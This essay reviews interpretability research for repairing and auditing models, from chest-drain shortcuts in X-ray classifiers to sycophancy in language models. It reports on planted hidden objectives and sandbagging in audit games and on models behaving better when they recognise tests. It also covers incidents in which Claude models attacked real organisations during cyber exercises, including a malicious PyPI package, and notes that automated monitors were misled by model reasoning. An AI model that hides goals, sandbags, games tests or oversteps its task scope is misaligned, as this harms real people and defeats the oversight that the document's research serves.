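*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies one repair method to both chest X-ray classifiers and language models. It appears to be the most direct test so far of whether a repair carries over from one to the other. The researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's product Silico is meant to let engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to Developments Today's *Mechanistic interpretability is moving from research idea toward product category*. *Don't Fight Backprop*,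 an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, puts the company's valuation at $1.25 billion.

The method adds a reliance penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task loss + *λ* × average of *ν*(*z*, *v*)²

Here *z* stands for the activations at a chosen layer, and *v* is a direction that represents the unwanted concept. The attribution *ν* measures how much the output depends on that direction, and *λ* sets the price of depending on it. In the simplest version, *ν* is the rate at which the model's score *s* changes as the activations move along *v*:

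*ν* = ∇*s*(*z*) · *v*

Suppose an X-ray network computes two numbers, *d* for a drain and *l* for the appearance of the lung. In the training data, both are 1 for every patient with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else. The scores 4*d*, 2*d* + 2*l* and 4*l* are then equal for every training patient, so the labels give no reason to prefer one. The squared attribution to the drain is 16, 4 and 0 respectively, so training with the penalty favours 4*l*.

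The network can still represent the drain, which matters if it has another output that should report drains. P-ClArC instead removes the concept for every output, which Delzer and Bender list as one of its drawbacks.

An earlier version of this idea, RR-ClArC, penalised the squared attribution along a direction. A still earlier method, "right for the right reasons", penalises the model's sensitivity to parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) improved on it in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* by also penalising sensitivity at slightly altered versions of each input, and found that marking 20% of the training examples could be enough. For 1,152 X-rays, that would still mean marking about 230 by hand, and a cue such as blur has no outline to mark.

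To calculate a concept's direction, Fel and colleagues need only examples with and without the concept. They subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. They first tried this on pictures of land birds and water birds, arranged so that the background perfectly predicted the kind of bird. When they retrained the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty and between 93% and 97.7% with one. The network could not have learned which cue to use from the 2,066 training pictures, because the background always matched the bird. That information came from 64 birds that the researchers placed on both backgrounds to calculate the direction.

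The direction of a trained probe worked less well than the difference between averages. In a version of the bird test where only the final part of the network was trained, worst-group accuracy was about 80% with the probe direction and about 90% with the difference between averages.

For example, suppose a drain adds 1 to the first of two activations, while a brighter scan adds the same amount to both. The best drain detector subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so its direction is (1, −1). A model that adds the two activations is insensitive to movement along (1, −1), so a penalty along that direction has no effect on it, even though its score rises by 1 whenever a drain appears. The difference between the average activations with and without a drain is (1, 0), and a penalty along that direction does penalise the model's use of the drain.

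Fel and colleagues also made the penalty depend on context. They trained a classifier of golf-ball pictures to rely on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. A similar rule might let a language model use a user's opinion when helping to argue a case and ignore it when giving a verdict, but the experiment used only pictures.

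### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

For the X-ray test, Fel and colleagues took 1,152 scans from the public CheXpert collection. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. An existing network, RAD-DINO, turned each scan into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a weighted sum of those numbers to make the diagnosis.

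They then trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two halves of the training data. For each feature, an AI agent (Claude Opus 5.5) looked at the five scans on which the feature was most active, with the active areas highlighted. It described what it saw and scored how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions. The first named drains as the problem and led to the selection of 24 features. The second asked for any cue that was not evidence of a collapsed lung, without mentioning drains, and led to 38 features, 18 of which were also in the first selection. Besides drains, the 38 features covered heart monitor leads, text at the top of the image and black padding at its edge.

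The agent therefore judged the features as well as labelling them, but it did not have to come up with the criteria itself. Even the general instructions listed the signs of a collapsed lung and named medical devices, image borders and printed text as typical spurious cues.

To turn the selected features into a direction, the researchers ranked 600 scans by how active those features were. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they then compared the top 40% of scans with the bottom 40%. Penalising up to eight directions at once worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains enter the chest at different places and angles.

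Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data, in which drains did not predict the diagnosis. With the agent's directions, several versions of the penalty did at least as well as training on balanced data. This is good evidence that the suspected cues contributed to the model's errors, since accuracy on the worst group rose once the model relied less on them.

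This result is much weaker evidence of a useful classifier. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so 56% is about 14 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 25 runs from 35% to 76%. The small advantage of some repairs over balanced training could easily be chance. The repair removed much of the harm from the shortcut, but an accuracy of 56% is barely better than a coin toss, so the model is still not reliable for these patients.

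Fel and colleagues call the procedure autonomous because they did not use drain labels to build the agent's directions. They still needed those labels to select the scans and choose the settings. The 600 scans contained 150 patients from each combination of drain and diagnosis, so the researchers had to know who had a drain to assemble them. In the 1,152 training scans, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, so comparing those patients with each other would not have shown what a drain adds. The researchers also chose the settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which requires drain labels.

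The drain shortcut was also well known before the experiment. A stricter test would use a planted shortcut that the researchers did not anticipate and the agent's instructions did not cover, with its labels withheld until final scoring.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy rises in the language model OLMo 3 during preference training, when the model learns to favour one answer over the other in each pair. To measure sycophancy, a tester asks the model multiple-choice questions, tells it that its answers are wrong, and counts how often it changes them.

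The cause is hard to find in the training data. When Fel and colleagues asked a language model to look for sycophantic answers, it flagged less than 1% of the data, and OLMo was learning to avoid more of the flagged answers than to prefer. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 training examples selected by a probe, which had little effect on sycophancy, although the same technique worked for other behaviours. They also tried six other training methods based on preferred and rejected answers, and all six produced at least as much sycophancy.

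The likely explanation is the source of the answers. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote most of the preferred answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote most of the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. As OLMo learns to favour the larger model's answers, it may pick up this difference too, although hardly any single answer shows it.

Fel and colleagues had to supply examples of the fault themselves. Their best direction came from pairs of replies to the same challenge, one apologising and giving in, the other standing firm. Adding or subtracting this direction could move the share of changed answers anywhere between 0% and 90%, so it affected the behaviour. But when a language model labelled the direction from the words that activated it most, the labels mostly described formatting and the boundaries between passages. Labels about agreement appeared only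 in the first eight layers.

The researchers then repeated the preference training with a penalty on how much the model's preference between two answers depended on this direction. One version worked well. It multiplies the model's sensitivity to the direction by the amount of the concept present in the activations:

*ν* = (∇*s*(*z*) · *v*) × (*z* · *v*)

With this penalty, models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters stayed about as sycophantic as before preference training and still made the usual benchmark gains. The result is least certain for the largest model, whose sycophancy had risen least without the penalty. Other versions of the penalty, data filtering and changes to the rewards reduced sycophancy only by losing benchmark gains, much as a lower learning rate would.

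The repair was also fairly local in the 7-billion-parameter model. Copying just five neighbouring layers from the repaired model into the ordinarily trained one achieved about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy without lowering the benchmark scores much.

The sycophancy score counts changed answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect result. An auditor would also have to check that the repaired model still accepts correction when the user is right. Both the test and the replies used to define the direction involved multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the experiment examined a narrow task in a general model. A model that keeps its correct answers to such questions when a user disagrees might still overpraise a user's business plan.

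### What carried over from the X-rays

The penalty itself worked in both the chest X-ray and language model experiments. Making the model rely less on a direction reduced the fault that the direction was supposed to explain, so this kind of repair does not require a model with a small fixed set of outputs.

However, the choice of penalty mattered much more in the language models than in the X-ray classifier. The classifier learned only a weighted sum *s* = *w* · *z*, whose gradient is *w* for every scan, so every version of the penalty is a multiple of (*w* · *v*)² and disappears when *w* · *v* = 0. In deep networks, the different versions are not guaranteed to disappear under the same condition. The researchers suspect that the unsuccessful versions need a visible sign of the behaviour in the data, but they have not established this. A developer who had copied an arbitrary version from the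 X-ray study could have concluded that the whole approach fails on language models.

The method for finding and naming the fault in X-ray models did not carry over to language models. An agent could recognise a drain from five highlighted X-rays, but the sycophancy direction had no comparably clear label, and the researchers looked for it only because a behavioural test had already revealed the problem. They also decided in advance that giving in to an unsupported challenge was wrong, just as the agent's instructions had defined reliance on medical devices as a fault.

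Both repairs also depended on examples that separated the fault from whatever normally accompanied it. For the X-ray models, these were scans balanced for the presence of a chest drain. For the language models, they were replies that differed in whether they gave in. People can assemble such examples once they suspect a particular fault, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault in a frontier model would have neither the examples nor a direction to penalise.

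Even after a successful repair, a detector that developers have used in training may no longer be a reliable check on the model.

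## How interpretability has served in audits of frontier models

Nobody has a list of the faults in a frontier model, so an auditor who finds none cannot check whether that result is correct. Researchers therefore plant a fault for auditors to find, as they did with X-ray classifiers, but they also train the language model not to disclose it.

### Blind audits of language models

Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking, which is earning a high score in training in ways the developers did not intend, and trained the model to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors detected the objective without knowing beforehand what it was. This shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to give a good estimate of how often they would.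 The same teams also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer.

A second game suggests that access to internals might matter most when a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access (sending prompts and reading replies) was not enough to identify them. A model that hides a skill can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks it.

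Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. One copy favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and a third writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem without solving it. They trained each behaviour into one copy with example conversations and into another with invented documents describing it. They then trained each of these copies not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which made 56 models in all.

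The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
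| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and replies that an "honesty" direction had altered | 22.3% |
| Chat and many replies whose first words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools work without examining the model's activations, by putting it in an unusual position where its training not to confess may have less effect. A second language model writes many different prompts for these tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

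How well the interpretability tools worked depended on how the researchers had made the model. They tested five tools that read or change activations, including SAEs and steering. The tools' average success rate compares with that of chat alone as follows.

| Planted through | Training not to confess | Effect of the interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
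| Conversations | Weaker | Within about a point of chat alone |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The averages slightly understate how well the better tools did, because they include steering towards honesty, which did about 11 points worse than chat on the easiest group. The other four tools must have averaged about 51% there. The strongest tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

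Interpretability tools helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. In the easiest version, the agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. However, two of the black-box tools led to the answer in 15 of 16 audits. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no interpretability tool helped. Having the model write in the user's role exposed the flattery almost every time, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

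A correct clue was often not enough for the agent to find the fault. In the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE highlighted features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for the cheat. A radiologist who sees a highlighted drain knows at once what it means, whereas the agent had to work out from a topic what the model might be doing wrong. Steering for honesty created a different problem, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

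The black-box tools may have succeeded partly because of how the faults were planted. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents describing their faults (up to 86.6%), which makes sense if the models start to reproduce those documents. A frontier model's faults probably don't come from such documents. Tests of heat maps have the same problem when the planted fault is a bright tag, which happens to suit the method.

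Audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on average on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviours from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even if such an audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 20% chance of a hidden behaviour only to about 16%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure false alarms. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses. An auditor of a real model would also have to decide whether any of the ten was true.

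These rates come from audits by a fairly small model, and the researchers expect better agents to use the tools more effectively. However, they trained each behaviour into the audited model deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a fault that develops over the whole of training.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In an audit of a released model, interpretability can change what the model represents about its own situation more directly than any prompt. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company tested the model for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognised the tests, so its good behaviour was weaker evidence of alignment.

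Steering offers a way to check whether the recognition affected the behaviour. Researchers typically calculate a direction *v* from prompts that do and don't look like tests, much as Fel and colleagues did for sycophancy, and subtract a multiple of it from the activations *h* while the model works:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

Auditors change a model's activations, then repeat the test and compare the behaviour. When they suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests this way, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The transcripts had already shown that the model recognised tests, and changing the activations gave evidence that this recognition affected the results.

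An experiment that subtracts the direction for test recognition from a model's activations needs a control, because any large change to the activations can disturb the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of 100 runs normally and in nine of 100 after the subtraction. If subtracting a random direction of the same size also produces nine, the disturbance caused the increase. If it produces one, recognition of the test was probably suppressing the misbehaviour. Even then, the auditor can't be sure the subtraction suppressed all of the recognition, since a direction calculated from obvious tests may miss subtler signs.

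Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case and named it among those that had influenced his thinking. The audit is a good example of partial understanding being useful, because the auditors could interfere with Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests without having to explain how it worked.

### Investigating real attacks

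In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must retrieve secret information from a simulated target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real targets as part of the simulation, so Anthropic's first explanation was that the models believed this.

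After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account of them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by registering an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploading a malicious package. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet in its reasoning as an elaborate simulation.

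The investigators compared this reasoning with several other kinds of evidence.

| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning | It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at about 1% of actions |
| Show the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Add signs of reality just before the model committed to the upload, then rerun it | The share of runs that mentioned the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act stayed at about 45% |
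| State outright that the host is on the public internet | No run continued with the original upload, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Translate activations into sentences | In 44 of 234 actions where the text called the environment simulated, the translation suggested it was real |
| Compare activations with those that usually precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, and at 8.2% in a comparison set |

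The last two rows come from interpretability. For the translations, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into a paragraph of text. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own, and weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. NLA output can include made-up content, and the comparison with single words is hard to interpret.

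Another reason for caution is that NLA text may describe information that did not influence what the model did next. At one point the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, while the NLA text described a real one that had just loaded. The activations could contain information about the page simply because the model was processing it. To interpret the 44 cases, we would want to know the method's false alarm rate, which is how often an NLA produces "this is real" when the model is working in an actual simulation and calls it one.

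The investigators learned more about what the model relied on by editing the transcript, which didn't require access to activations. Researchers likewise learned more about the horse tags and X-ray letters by editing images. Signs that the situation was real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed its actions. An unambiguous statement stopped the original upload. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier.

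The other two cases from July show a similar division of work. An internal research model had spent a long time testing whether its internet access was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Interpretability found a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the transcript, where the model kept finding reasons to carry on after establishing that its access was real. Otherwise, the analysis of its reasoning found no hidden belief that the environment was real. When the investigators asked the model follow-up questions, they found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 responses that argued for continuing and in none of those that chose to stop. At a rate of about 5%, though, finding none would be informative only if at least 60 responses chose to stop.

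Reading, questioning and editing were enough to explain Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly clearly. The model identified the website as a real company's but treated attacking it as permitted by the exercise. About two thirds of runs went on to access the site, and adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed that share. A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

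So the evidence from the model's internals added some support to a conclusion that other methods had already reached. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the written reasoning had misled the company in July. It also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when the investigators showed it only the actions and their results.

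A second investigation concerned tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with the open internet available and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities. The testers could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Researchers would most like to use a model's internals for questions like this, because its written account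 may be unreliable.

Nothing in Anthropic's audit before release had indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never tested the model on cybersecurity exercises that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within their scope. Like the untreated patients in the drain example, these exercises were a subgroup on which the model did badly and that nobody had scored separately.

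When Anthropic later recreated such an exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs of the newer models, the model's reasoning treated the environment as simulated, this time correctly. Believing they are in a simulation seems to make these models behave worse, although recognising a test seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, so an auditor can't assume that test results always err in the same direction.

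### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main uses are catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

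One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that the number of incidents is growing, and investigating them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These are strong reasons to want better tools, but they don't show that the present ones are good enough, and the Mythos 5 investigation suggests that they often aren't.

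Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, after disappointing results with SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering towards practical problems on which it can measure progress. The team considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so it looks for uses that don't need complete explanations. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, for instance, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can collect evidence for and against each explanation of that act without showing that the whole model is sound.

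This choice makes sense given what the methods can do, but it leaves a gap for auditors. Someone who vouches for a model needs evidence that a fault is absent, and the DeepMind team has explicitly given up trying to prove this. Explaining a known incident is closer to what DeGrave and colleagues did when they used heat maps to find out why Covid-19 detectors had failed on outside scans.

Nanda has also argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The methods make errors and can overlook a mechanism, so finding no deception doesn't prove that there is none. He still wants to keep interpretability as one layer of defence, because behavioural tests are unreliable too, especially when a model recognises that it is being tested.

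How much an extra check helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 30% of deceptive models. Only 9% escape both if their errors are independent, but 30% still do if both miss the same models. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's first reading of the transcript and its automated monitor were both wrong because both relied on the model's reasoning. A check on activations uses a different source, so its errors may differ, but nobody knows by how much for deception in frontier models. Measuring this would require deceptive models that researchers have identified by some other means.

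### What METR's agreement rested on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company considered catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment unlikely. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context is very unlikely. It also argues that misalignment limited to some contexts would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Evidence from inside a model bears most directly on the claims about unnoticed misalignment, for which Anthropic also relies on its experience with earlier models and its knowledge of their training.

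METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

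A verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities doesn't last as models become more capable. Suppose, roughly, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it would get past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 2%, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, the auditor would need evidence that lowered the estimated chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.5%.

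In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not use them to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements concern the ability to do AI research, not the ability to deceive or sabotage, but they show how quickly an auditor can lose the simplest argument for safety, which is that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm.

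This argument doesn't apply to X-ray classifiers. Hospitals buy them to detect disease, and a weak classifier is no safer because it can miss disease that a patient has.

### What takes the place of the outside hospital

Scans from Indiana hospitals exposed a weakness in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, and nobody had to understand the network to see its score drop. The hospitals had collected the scans and diagnoses for their own purposes, and the detector's developers had no influence over which patients were in the data.

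Outside auditors of frontier models mostly depend on the developer for both access and permission to publish. Both varied widely in METR's work with Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team of six would have access similar to an employee's.

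| Assessment | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of Mythos 5, June | The model through its programming interface, and a little extra information | Not part of the published summary |
| Misalignment risk, October | The internal version of the risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Acceleration of AI research, November | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
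| Employee-like access, announced in October | Much of what Anthropic's staff can see | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |

Readers of an audit need to know which of these arrangements it used. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels for this purpose, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. More access does not always mean more public evidence, as the November assessment shows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

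Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That would make it much harder for a developer to hide a known problem, but it would help less with a problem the developer hasn't noticed. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it knew of no test that exposed the behaviour behind the PyPI attack, so an evaluator with all of Anthropic's knowledge wouldn't have known of one either. The Indiana hospitals, by contrast, contributed cases the developers had never seen.

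UK AISI's cybersecurity tests come closer to that. A separate organisation ran them under its own conditions, and the nine runs out of 43 give a rate to compare with those of later models. But the conditions were unusually permissive, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The institute also had no diagnosis to compare the model with. It could establish what the agent did, but it couldn't be sure what the agent believed at the time.

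Real-world incidents also provide new cases, but they harm people and are harder to turn into a rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would be misleading because few of those transcripts involved both an impossible task and an open connection to the internet. A useful rate would divide by the number of times a model faced such a situation, including the times it stopped.

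METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could help METR count uneventful cases too. It also lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with the investigators.
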